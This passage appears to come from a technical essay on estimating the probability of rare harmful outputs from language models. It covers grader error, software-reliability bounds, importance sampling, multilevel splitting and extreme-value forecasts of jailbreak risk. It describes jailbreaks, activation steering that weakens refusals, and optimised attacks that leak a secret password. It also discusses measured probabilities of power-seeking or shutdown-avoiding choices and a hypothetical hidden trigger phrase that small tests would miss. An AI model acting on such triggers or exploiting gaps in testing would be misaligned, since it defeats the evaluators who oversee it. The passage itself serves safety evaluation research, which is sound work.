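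A second check can get below the floor. People could read the 1,001 flagged answers and find the real one. The false alarms would then only add reading time, provided the readers make almost no mistakes. The human raters in *PresenceBench* agreed on 99.72% of verdicts, which is excellent by ordinary standards but still means they disagreed on about one in 360.

Reading the flagged answers doesn't reveal failures that the grader missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge of customer transactions that detected only about a fifth of failure patterns. If a grader is known to catch 20% of failures, a thousand answers without a flag put the true failure rate below about 1.5%, five times the usual bound. The absence of flags gives no bound if nobody has measured what share of failures the grader catches.

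### What safety-critical software taught

The same arithmetic applies to aircraft controls. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a requirement that the chance of failure during a ten-hour flight be at most one in a billion. A system that just meets this requirement fails about once in 10^10 hours. On average, one copy would have to run for more than a million years before it failed, and 10,000 copies running in parallel would take 114 years to produce the first failure.

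Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second and the system receives one input a day in service, the expected test time falls from 1.14 million years to 1.32 years. A chatbot is closer to this exception than a flight computer is, because a developer can sample short answers on thousands of machines at once. Collecting three million failure-free answers may be feasible, but probably not if each sample is an agent task that takes several hours.

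Butler and Finelli also noted that someone has to determine whether each output is correct, which can take longer than producing it. Nearly two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observed that cheap computing had made very extensive simulated testing feasible. The remaining doubts therefore concerned other matters, such as whether the program that checks the outputs is trustworthy. Grader error is the same problem in language model testing.

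The two researchers' original argument, in Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, was Bayesian: it started from a prior belief about the failure rate and updated it with the test results. For an observer who knows nothing beforehand, the chance that a system which has run for a time t₀ without failure will survive a further time t is

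t₀/(t₀ + t).

The chance of surviving another period of the same length is therefore one half. The same formula holds approximately for rollouts. After 1,000 clean answers, the chance that the next 1,000 are all clean is about one half, and the chance that the next billion are all clean is about one in a million.

### Whether prior knowledge can help

An observer with strong prior beliefs can claim more, but most of the support for the claim then comes from those beliefs. Littlewood and Strigini take a case where the required median time to failure is a million hours and only a thousand hours of testing are possible. In the simplest version of their model, the observer must already believe the median is 999,000 hours before a thousand hours without a failure can raise it to a million.

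They doubted that anyone could justify such beliefs from a good development record. If a method has succeeded all n times it was tried, and we know nothing else about it, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten reliable products in a row, the next would still have a one-in-twelve chance of falling short. Even this figure assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and software has no accepted measure of similarity.

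Later work uses prior knowledge more cautiously. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, apply conservative Bayesian inference to self-driving cars, for which road tests alone would take an infeasible number of miles. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, for example "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is below one in ten million". Many prior distributions fit this statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

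Suppose the claim to establish is that the rate is below one in a million, with 95% confidence. The rule of three requires three million clean trials. With the 90% belief just described, the least favourable prior puts 90% of the probability at exactly one in ten million and the remaining 10% just above one in a million. After n clean trials, the confidence in the claim is

0.9 · e^(−n/10⁷) / (0.9 · e^(−n/10⁷) + 0.1 · e^(−n/10⁶)),

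which reaches 95% at about 830,000 trials. That is a real saving. But an assessor who starts with 50% confidence needs about 3.3 million trials and gains nothing, while one who starts with 95% needs no trials at all. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise concludes that the method can make testing feasible for those who already have fairly high confidence.

The difficulty is then to justify the initial figure. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) suggests finding what fraction of similar systems that passed similar checks proved free of safety faults in long use. For a new language model, this would require earlier models with comparable training and checks, and a reliable record of their failures after release. Correlated tests can also undo the saving. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using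 Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, cite results in which small departures from independence significantly affected the conclusions.

Some prior evidence is about whether a program has any relevant faults. A program with none will never fail. Littlewood and Strigini thought in 2011 that this evidence deserved more attention. A language model that samples from its full vocabulary cannot be faultless in this sense, because every token has a probability above zero, and so does every harmful text short enough to fit in an answer.

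Another response is to require less reliability from the software. Littlewood and Strigini described British nuclear guidelines that did not allow anyone to assume a failure rate below one in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software. About 30,000 representative tests without a failure can support that figure with 95% confidence. Separate safety mechanisms have to provide the rest of the protection.

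## Estimating the probability of a specified rare output

Nearly all rollouts in plain sampling produce ordinary answers, so they reveal little about rare ones. Someone who specifies the rare output in advance can look for it more efficiently. Wu and Hilton studied a simple version of this problem in October 2024. A small language model receives a random prompt from a known distribution D, and its answer is the most likely next token. The task is to estimate the probability r that this answer is a particular token, such as "tree".

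They picked tokens whose probability r is between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and gave each method a budget of about 65,536 runs of the model. If r is one in ten million, plain sampling with this budget gives an estimate of zero more than 99% of the time.

Rare outputs matter mainly because they may become common when the inputs change. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) imagines a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could give it newspaper articles with altered dates, but a capable model might notice inconsistencies and realise it is being tested. They could instead randomise details they can't predict, such as the president's name, so that at least a few of the resulting texts are convincing. The bad behaviour would then have a tiny but non-zero probability, which a good estimator could detect even if no convincing text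 appeared in a sample.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws prompts from a different distribution, under which the rare output is common, and corrects for the change. Let p(x) be the probability of prompt x under D, and q(x) its probability under the new distribution. A prompt that triggers the output counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1, and any other prompt counts as zero. The estimate of r is the average of these values over all the prompts drawn.

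Suppose every prompt has two words, each drawn independently from a list of 1,000 equally likely words. The model answers "leaf" only to the prompt "tree tree", so the true probability is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 10^-6. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. Choose a new distribution in which each word is "tree" half the time. The prompt "tree tree" now has a probability of 0.25.
2. Compute its weight, which is 10^-6 / 0.25 = 4 × 10^-6.
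3. Draw 100 prompts from the new distribution. Say that 27 of them are "tree tree".
4. Average the weights: 27 × 4 × 10^-6 / 100 = 1.08 × 10^-6.

With 100 prompts, the typical error of this estimate is about 17%. Plain sampling would need about 33 million prompts to be as accurate.

If the new distribution rarely draws some of the triggers, most estimates can be too low, even though they are correct on average. Suppose the model also answers "leaf" to "river stone", which doubles the true probability to 2 × 10^-6. The new distribution draws this prompt once in four million times, so a run of 100 prompts will almost certainly miss it and give an estimate of about 10^-6. About one run in 40,000 will include it, with a weight of 4, and give an estimate of 4%.

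Wu and Hilton used two methods to choose the new distribution. The gradient method (ITGIS) estimates how much each possible token, at each position in the prompt, would raise the target's logit. It then makes the helpful tokens more likely, but still draws the token at each position independently. The random-walk method (MHIS) changes a prompt one token at a time and favours prompts that give the target a high logit. It can therefore find combinations of tokens that raise the logit only when they occur together, such as when the last two tokens must be the same.

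### Quadratic Logit Decomposition

Importance sampling fails if nobody can find a prompt that triggers the output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that scrambles its input. Finding an input that makes the function produce a particular result is infeasible, but treating its output as random makes the probability of that result easy to estimate.

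Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) is designed to estimate the probability of a rare output without finding an input that triggers it. It uses the model's last activations, a list of 512 numbers that one fixed linear step converts into all the logits. QLD runs the model on n prompts and splits each resulting list into a part a, which lies along one chosen direction, and a remainder b. It then adds every a to every b, which gives n² candidate lists, and calculates the share of them that would make the target the top token.

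For example, suppose the model produces the target output only when both parts are unusually large, and each part is that large on one prompt in 10,000. If the parts are independent, the target's probability is 10^-8. A sample of 65,536 prompts will probably contain none where both parts are large, but it will contain about 6.6 large values of each part. Pairing every value of one part with every value of the other gives 4.3 billion pairs. Both values are large in about 43 of them, so the estimate is 10^-8, which matches the true probability. A sorting step avoids checking the pairs one at a time.

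Recombining helps most when both parts contribute equally to the output. The number of prompts needed then falls from about 1/r to about 1/√r, or from 100 million to 10,000 in this example. Recombining doesn't help if the output depends on only one part, so Wu and Hilton chose the direction in which the smallest departure from the average activations makes the model output the target.

Recombining is valid only if a and b are independent, meaning that knowing one does not help predict the other. The method rescales the activations so that the two parts are uncorrelated, but this removes only linear relationships between them. Suppose a is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and b is always a². The correlation is zero, because b is the same for −1 as for 1, yet a determines b completely. The pair a = 1, b = 0 never occurs, but recombining gives it a probability of 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. The pair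 a = 1, b = 1 has probability 1/3, but recombining gives it 2/9. Assuming independence can therefore make an estimate too high or too low.

### How the methods compared

Wu and Hilton tested transformers with one, two and four layers on eight input distributions, including random English words, fragments of Python code and strings of hexadecimal digits. In every distribution, each token is independent of the others. They developed the methods on four distributions and kept the other four for the final test. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) prompts from each distribution. They usually selected 256 target tokens whose probabilities fell in the chosen range.

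They scored each estimate r̂ with the Itakura–Saito loss:

loss = r/r̂ − ln(r/r̂) − 1.

A perfect estimate has a loss of zero. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, so the loss penalises underestimates more heavily. An estimate of zero would have an infinite loss. To avoid this, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a fitted formula that, among other things, adds a small constant.

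| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess (plain sampling) | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Normal curve fitted to the logits | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, gradient (ITGIS) | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk (MHIS) | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best on average, and QLD came between it and the simple baselines. The random walk overtook the gradient method on the larger models, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in them. Even the best scores are modest. A method would get a loss of 1.5 if every estimate were about four times too low, or about eleven times too high.

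QLD improved with many more prompts, but only up to a point, and it remained worse than importance sampling. Wu and Hilton conclude that the limit comes from the independence assumption. QLD has a practical advantage because it can use one set of prompts for all the target tokens, while importance sampling needs a separate search for each.

An estimator could also help remove a behaviour. If the estimate changes smoothly with the model's weights, training can adjust the weights to lower it. With importance sampling, this amounts to adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that cause a failure and train the model on them. With QLD, it could reduce the probability of a failure that nobody has managed to trigger. Wu and Hilton make this argument but report no such training. It might not work, because training could instead lower the estimate by making the method less accurate,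 for example by changing how a and b depend on each other without changing the true probability.

### Multilevel splitting

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, July 2026) studies the same models, distributions and range of probabilities. Its method, GA-AMLS, adapts adaptive multilevel splitting, which breaks one very rare event into a series of fairly common ones.

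The method gives each list of activations a score, equal to the target's logit minus the highest logit of any other token. The target wins when this score reaches zero. The estimate proceeds in rounds:

1. Run the model on 65,536 prompts and fit a probability distribution to the resulting activations.
2. Take 2,000 of these lists and find the score that the top 40% of them reach.
3. Discard the other 60% and copy the survivors until there are 2,000 lists again.
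4. Move each copy through 900 small random steps. The steps follow the fitted distribution, but the method rejects any step that takes the score below the current threshold.
5. Repeat from the second step with a higher threshold until the threshold reaches zero, then multiply together the shares that survived each round.

Each full round multiplies the estimate by 0.4, so 22 rounds reach a probability of 0.4^22, or about 1.8 × 10^-9, even though each round only requires samples from the top 40% of its population.

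Activations suit this method because they can change by tiny amounts, whereas a prompt can only change by whole tokens. But some of the activations it reaches may not correspond to any possible prompt. The estimate also depends on the fitted distribution, which treats all 512 numbers as independent after rescaling. Parulekar and Liu still assume independence, but in a form that is easier to inspect and replace.

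The fit of the distribution matters most far from the average, where data are scarce. In a check on 12 target tokens with hexadecimal prompts, Parulekar and Liu replaced their usual distribution with a normal curve, which makes extreme values much less likely. The share of estimates that were at least a thousand times too low rose from 8% to 92%. For Python code and English words, the choice of distribution made little difference.

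### When the best method depends on the cost of errors

Parulekar and Liu object to the fitted adjustment in the earlier comparison because it requires the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. They propose a loss that stays finite when the estimate is zero:

loss = r^(α−2) · ∫ (t − r)/(t + ε)^α dt, with t running from r to r̂.

The small number ε keeps the loss finite. Because of the factor in front, an estimate that is ten times too low gives about the same loss whether the true probability is 10^-5 or 10^-9. The exponent α sets the balance between the penalties for overestimates and underestimates. At α = 1.5, an estimate that is ten times too high gives about the same loss as one that is ten times too low. A larger α penalises underestimates more, and α = 2 with ε = 0 gives the Itakura–Saito loss.

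These are the average losses, which are comparable only within the same α:

| Method | α = 1.5, 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | α = 2, 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHIS | 456 | 453 | 380 | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |
| ITGIS | 225 | 443 | 707 | 83,800 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 | 8 | 2,017 | 857 |
| Multilevel splitting | 17 | 51 | 28 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,547 |

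When overestimates and underestimates are penalised equally, multilevel splitting does best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly ties with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates are penalised more, QLD does best on all three, because it tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, and so incurs the heavier penalty less often. A developer screening for catastrophic behaviour might therefore prefer QLD, while one who has to investigate every alarm might prefer multilevel splitting.

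QLD's estimates are still not safe upper bounds. At α = 2, its average loss on hexadecimal prompts in the two-layer model was about 14,600. Some of its estimates must have been far too low, because even an estimate a billion times too high gives a loss of only about 20.

Importance sampling, which did best in the earlier comparison, now ranks last, mainly because it often returns zero. At a true probability of 10^-7, the penalty for an estimate of zero is about 330 when α = 1.5 and about 300,000 when α = 2. The earlier adjustment had turned those zeros into small positive numbers. Parulekar and Liu also corrected an error in the public code for QLD, which improved its results.

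The ranking is less certain for the rarest tokens because their "true" probabilities are estimates. A token with a probability of 10^-9 appears about four times in 4.3 billion prompts, so its measured frequency has a standard error of about 48%. Multilevel splitting's advantage is concentrated among the rarer tokens, and it no longer beat QLD consistently at α = 1.5 when Parulekar and Liu dropped the tokens with the fewest appearances.

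Multilevel splitting is also far from accurate. Its average loss of 17 at α = 1.5 is the same as if every estimate were wrong by a factor of about 100. Close agreement between repeated runs is not evidence that an estimate is right. In a repeat study that included some of the method's worst cases, runs on the same token typically agreed to within about 25%, but the standard deviation of the errors across tokens ranged from a factor of 5 to a factor of more than 1,000, depending on the model and the prompts.

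Multilevel splitting also takes 300 to 400 times as long to run as QLD and three to seven times as long as importance sampling. On the two-layer model, a single estimate took over 100 times the arithmetic of 65,536 forward passes. With that much arithmetic, plain sampling could run more than six million prompts. A one-in-100,000 output would appear about 65 times, and the same prompts would work for every target token. Judged by arithmetic alone, multilevel splitting is worth using only for outputs rarer than about one in a million.

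### From one token to a whole answer

All these experiments concern a single token from a tiny model. Wu and Hilton point out that a developer could simply block a dangerous token, but the behaviours that worry them involve long answers or a series of actions.

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, estimated the probabilities of unusual 100-token continuations from TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on children's stories. They looked for text that is very hard to read according to a standard formula based on word and sentence length. Their method cuts a continuation at a random point, lets the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result by a rule that favours less readable text. A correction then recovers the original probabilities, as in importance sampling.

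This method generated about as many tokens as plain sampling, roughly 400 million, but estimated probabilities orders of magnitude smaller. Doubling the length of the runs changed some of the smallest estimates by nearly their full size, so Dorman and colleagues think these estimates are probably correct only in order of magnitude. Many of the least readable texts were long repetitions such as "rururu", to which the model gave surprisingly high probabilities.

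Readability suits this approach because it changes gradually, so the method can move towards the rare text in small steps. Multilevel splitting uses the gap between two logits for the same purpose. Many harmful behaviours have no such gradual measure. An agent either deletes the backups or leaves them alone, and most transcripts in which it leaves them alone don't show how close it came to deleting them. Dorman and colleagues expect such cases to require a substitute measure that rises gradually as the behaviour becomes more likely.

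### Harmful answers from larger models

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to larger open models, including Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. They kept each harmful request fixed and estimated its elicitation probability at temperature 1. To make harmful answers more common, they altered the model by adding a vector to its activations that weakens its tendency to refuse. They then sampled answers from the altered model and gave each harmful answer y to request x the weight

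P_original(y | x) / P_altered(y | x).

Both probabilities are easy to compute exactly, since the answer is already known.

With greedy decoding, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 requests. When Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Importance sampling generally matched these direct measurements with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

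This is good evidence for probabilities down to about one in 10,000, but not much lower, because an answer that rare appears only once, on average, in 10,000 samples. The comparison also leaves out requests for which direct sampling found no harmful answer, 82% of them for Olmo. Some published estimates are far smaller, down to 5 × 10^-12 for one request to Phi-4, and direct sampling can't confirm them.

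An estimate for one request may also be a poor guide to similar ones. Phi-4 had an estimated probability of about one in a million of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase the question 25 times, without trying to get around Phi-4's refusal, and for one paraphrase the estimated probability was 19%. Estimating the risk in actual use therefore requires estimates for many requests and a method of extrapolating from them, such as the extreme-value forecasts of Jones and colleagues.

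### What a harmful series of actions would add

Longer outputs make importance sampling harder because each output's weight is a product with one factor per token. Suppose the logarithm of each factor varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. Over 100 tokens, the logarithm of the weight has a standard deviation of 1, so weights typically vary by a factor of about 3. Over 10,000 tokens, the standard deviation is 10 and the factor is about 22,000. A few samples then dominate the average, and the estimate becomes unreliable.

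Angell and colleagues can limit this by letting the altered model generate only the start of the answer. The original model generates the rest, so each of those tokens contributes a factor of exactly 1. This should work well when the opening decides whether the model refuses. It would probably help less with an agent that does something harmful only after forty normal steps.

A tester can calculate the weight for an agent without knowing how likely each response from its tools and users is, provided the same tools and users respond to both versions of the model. The probabilities of their responses then cancel out. The tester still needs a realistic environment to run the agent in. Angell and colleagues give a formula of this kind for conversations with a simulated user, but they tested only single requests and models that don't reason before answering.

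Importance sampling also does not correct for the grader's false alarms, which set a minimum for the estimated rate, as they do in plain sampling.

Finally, the altered model may make only some kinds of harm more common, just as the new distribution in the earlier example favoured "tree tree" and neglected "river stone". Weakening refusals should bring out harmful answers that the model normally withholds, but it may do little to bring out sabotage by an agent that was never asked to do anything harmful. The estimate would then almost always be too low, and nobody could tell from the samples. This is one reason Hilton and his colleagues at ARC have turned to calculating such probabilities from the weights without samples, so far in much simpler networks.

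## Forecasting rare failures at larger scale from a small test

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get past a model's safety training. In Anthropic's *Forecasting rare behaviors*, Jones and colleagues explain that a type of jailbreak can fail in thousands of test attempts and still work after a million attempts in actual use. Importance sampling can estimate the elicitation probability of one harmful request, but a developer also needs to know about millions of requests that nobody has written yet. The paper measures the elicitation probability of every prompt in a small test and extrapolates from the highest ones.

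This works even if every answer in the test is harmless, because the highest elicitation probability still shows how close the model came to failing. A larger set of prompts will usually have a higher maximum, and Jones and colleagues found that this maximum rises regularly enough to forecast.

### Three measures of risk

Jones and colleagues define three measures for a deployment of n prompts:

- The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n prompts ("query" is their word for a prompt).
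- The behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as 50%.
- The aggregate risk is the chance that at least one answer shows the behaviour if the model answers each prompt once. It equals 1 − (1 − e(x₁)) · (1 − e(x₂)) · … · (1 − e(xₙ)).

Worst-query risk, behaviour frequency and aggregate risk can differ widely. If 10,000 prompts each have an elicitation probability of 0.01%, the worst-query risk is 0.01% and the behaviour frequency is zero, because no prompt exceeds the 50% threshold, yet the aggregate risk is 63%. If one prompt has an elicitation probability of 63% and the others have zero, the aggregate risk is the same, but the worst-query risk is 63% and the behaviour frequency is one in 10,000. A developer could remove the risk in the second case by blocking that one prompt, but blocking a single prompt would barely reduce it in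 the first.

All three forecasts use the same curve, Q(n), which gives the elicitation probability that one prompt in n exceeds. Q(n) is the forecast of the worst-query risk. The behaviour frequency is 1/n at the n where Q(n) equals the threshold. For the aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues simulate a deployment by drawing elicitation probabilities at random. They use measured values for common prompts and values from the extrapolated curve for rarer ones.

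### A straight line through the highest scores

The method first converts each elicitation probability p into a score:

s = −ln(−ln p).

It then relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs such as floods. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent values approximately follows one of three types of distribution. One of them is the Gumbel distribution, for which the chance of exceeding s is

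1 − exp(−exp(−(s − μ)/β)),

where μ sets the location and β the spread. When s is large, the inner exponential is a tiny number z, and 1 − exp(−z) is almost exactly z. The chance of exceeding s is then about exp(−(s − μ)/β). Setting this equal to 1/n and taking logarithms gives

s(n) = μ + β ln n.

The highest score therefore rises linearly with ln n, where n is the number of prompts, so every tenfold increase in n adds the same amount. Individual scores need not follow a Gumbel distribution as long as their maximum does. Jones and colleagues fit the line by least squares to the ten highest test scores and extend it to the size of the deployment.

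For example, suppose the worst prompt has an elicitation probability of 10^-6 among 100 prompts and 10^-4 among 1,000. The score rises by 0.405 between them, so the line adds 0.405 for each further factor of ten:

| Prompts | −ln p | Score | Worst-query risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | −2.63 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 9.21 | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 6.14 | −1.81 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.09 | −1.41 | 1.7% |

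Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p by two thirds, so −ln p follows a power law in that number. Taking a second logarithm keeps the forecast probability between 0 and 1. With only one, the forecast would keep rising a hundredfold with each tenfold increase, reaching 100% at 100,000 prompts and then exceeding it. The line based on two logarithms reaches 50% at about 2.4 billion prompts, so the forecast behaviour frequency for that threshold is one in 2.4 billion.

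Jones and colleagues expected the Gumbel type because of an analogy with training, where the logarithm of a model's average error falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of computing effort. Choosing the worst of n prompts is also a kind of optimisation, with n as the effort. The analogy is a reason to try the method, but the evidence for it comes from experiments.

### How accurate the forecasts were

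The main experiments used 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each question, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts meant to draw out the answer, using a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to be helpful without refusing. They removed prompts that already contained the answer's key word, then measured how Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, which had not been trained as assistants, responded to the rest.

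From each pool they drew tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts and separate simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000, so these experiments do not check the forecasts on real traffic. They used three proxies for harm:

- the probability of one fixed sentence that contains the answer;
- the probability of the key word in that sentence, given the words before it, which matters if an attacker can write the start of the model's answer;
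- the share of sampled answers that contain the key word anywhere.

The comparison method fits a normal curve to all the scores in the test, which is equivalent to assuming that −ln p is log-normal. Ordinary prompts largely determine that curve, even though the forecast concerns extreme ones. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten:

| Forecast | Proxy | Gumbel-tail fit | Log-normal fit |
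|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | Fixed sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | Key word | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | Fixed sentence | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. For the worst-query risk, 72% of the Gumbel-tail forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The average error fell from 2.0 for tests of 100 prompts to 1.3 for tests of 1,000.

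The Gumbel-tail fit underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. A developer would usually prefer overestimates, because an underestimate can make an unsafe model look safe.

The fixed sentence does not represent harmful help in general well, so Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment with sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used 10,000 prompts, with 100 to 500 answers to each. The forecasts had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. Assuming that the deployment's maximum would equal the test's gave an error of 0.47, or a factor of three. But a probability much below 1% cannot be measured from 100 answers, which limits the possible error to about two orders of magnitude. The deployments were also no larger than 10,000 prompts, and an answer that mentioned the key word in a warning would count as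 harmful.

Jones and colleagues also tested forecasts for ordinary use, without attackers. They generated about 100,000 system prompts (the standing instructions a company gives a model) for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the log-normal fit. When no test prompt had pushed that probability above 50%, the errors were 14 and 18 points. The two methods were about equally accurate at forecasting combined results over ten questions.

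Angell and colleagues replaced the proxies with harm probabilities estimated by importance sampling. They took 309 harmful requests with 25 paraphrases of each, measured 30% of these prompts, and predicted the chance that at least one of the remaining prompts would have a harm probability above various thresholds. If a share q of prompts exceeds a threshold, that chance is 1 − (1 − q)^n for n remaining prompts. The predictions matched the results well, but the test was easy because the unseen set was only 2.3 times as large as the measured one, and the random split put paraphrases of nearly every request in both.

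### Power laws over repeated attempts

An attacker can also try the same request many times. Several experiments have found that the average chance that every attempt fails falls as a power law, so each tenfold increase in attempts divides it by the same factor. This is surprising, because if one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially with k.

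Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain how both can be true. Suppose p varies evenly between 0 and 1 across requests. A request with p = 0.5 has only a 0.2% chance of surviving nine attempts, but the average chance across all requests is

∫ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1), with p running from 0 to 1,

which is 10% after nine attempts and 1% after 99. The easy requests soon succeed, and the average increasingly depends on requests with a tiny p.

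More generally, if the density of requests near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), the average failure rate falls as k^(−b). Under mild conditions, a power law in the average also implies a density of this form. Schaeffer and colleagues found such distributions in data on small language models solving 128 mathematics problems and on attempts to jailbreak commercial models with 159 harmful requests. One model, Llama 3 8B, had no concentration of requests near p = 0. Attackers eventually succeeded with every request, and the average failure rate fell faster than any power law.

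One can therefore forecast the result of many attempts by estimating how p varies across requests. In simulated data, this method estimated the exponent b with about a tenth of the error of a line fitted directly to the success rates. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) extended the method with a beta-binomial model, in which each request's p comes from a flexible curve called a beta distribution and the number of successes then varies by chance.

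Power laws over repeated attempts depend on the requests with the lowest elicitation probabilities, whereas the forecasts of Jones and colleagues depend on those with the highest, so evidence for one does not support the other. There is also no general reason to expect a power law on every set of requests. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that power laws appear partly because benchmark designers choose problems that vary widely in difficulty, and partly because researchers pay more attention to neat patterns.

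### Ten points and a straight tail

The Gumbel-tail fit uses only ten scores, so its slope is uncertain. Even if the tail is perfectly straight, the gaps between ten scores give only nine independent pieces of evidence about the slope, and the best possible estimate has a standard error of about 1/√9, or one third, of the slope. In the worked example, changing the slope by two standard errors moves the forecast for 100,000 prompts from 1.7% to 0.09% in one direction and 9% in the other. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts are sensitive to the particular test set and suggest adding uncertainty estimates.

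Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, analysed this error mathematically and also found that part of it is systematic. The fit assumes that about one prompt in 1,000 would exceed the highest of 1,000 scores. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, the true fraction is smaller, so the fitted line usually rises too quickly. If the tail is straight and the deployment is ten times as large as the test, the forecast score is too high by about as much as the true score would rise if the deployment more than doubled. This probably helps explain why Jones and colleagues saw more overestimates than underestimates.

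The tail may also curve. Extreme value theory doesn't rule this out, because the normal distribution belongs to the Gumbel type and its tail isn't straight. If the scores in the worked example followed a normal curve through the same two points, the worst-query risk would be 0.7% among 100,000 prompts and 14% among a billion. The straight line gives 1.7% and 45%. Jones and colleagues checked the method on deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test, and they expect it to extend to billions of prompts with only slightly more extrapolation. That is plausible only if the tail stays straight well beyond the range they checked.

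In this example the line is too high, but it can also be too low. Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on 85,601 real prompts that a moderation system had marked as toxic, taken from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They forecast the risk that a model would start its reply with an offensive word. For each of eleven open models, with 270 million to 32 billion weights, the typical forecast was too low for at least some deployment sizes. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was furthest below the true maximum, that maximum was between 5 and 246 times the forecast, with no clear trend as models grew.

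Those tests contained only 44 prompts, so ten scores would make up nearly a quarter of the sample and hardly count as extremes. But the problem persisted in larger tests. With 5,000 test prompts and deployments of 50,000, the forecasts were too high on average for several other scores, including reply length and toxicity. Schwarzer and Niekum suspect that these scores approach a ceiling that the line doesn't account for, but their further checks did not confirm this. For a score based on the log-probability of harmful tokens, forecasts for deployments ten times the test size were too low with 1,000 test prompts and too high with 25,000, so a developer can't assume that the method will overestimate the risk rather than underestimate it.

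### One trigger phrase

Suppose the model in the worked example also has a hidden trigger. If a prompt contains a certain phrase, the model gives harmful instructions 99% of the time. One prompt in 100,000 contains the phrase in both the test and deployment, and the scores of all other prompts follow the straight line.

A test of 1,000 prompts has a 99% chance of missing the phrase. Its ten highest scores then look the same as they would without the trigger, and the forecast worst-query risk for a deployment of a million prompts is 6.5%. The true risk is 99%, because a million prompts will almost certainly include the phrase. The error in the behaviour frequency is even larger. The line implies that one prompt in 2.4 billion has an elicitation probability above 50%, but the true share is at least one in 100,000.

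Fitting the ten scores more closely would make the forecaster more confident without making the forecast more accurate. The same test results could come from a model without the trigger, so no calculation based on those results alone can distinguish the two models. The rule of three still gives a correct bound because it assumes nothing about the shape of the tail. Its upper bound on the share of prompts with such a high elicitation probability is about 0.3%, which is 300 times the true share. The test would need about 300,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of including the phrase at least once.

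Schwarzer and Niekum created a milder version of this problem with a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, instructed to keep a password secret. Most prompts were moderately difficult attacks, but 0.32% were much stronger ones that a computer search had optimised against the model. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of these stronger attacks, while a deployment of 891 prompts usually contained at least one. The typical forecast of the highest leak probability was off by a factor of nearly 60.

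Real models may have fewer sharp jumps, but Angell and colleagues found with Phi-4 that a simple paraphrase can also raise the probability of harm enormously. If such wordings are common enough to appear in the test, their scores become part of the tail and the forecast can account for them. The forecast can fail when deployment includes kinds of prompt that were too rare to appear in the test.

### When deployment prompts differ from the test

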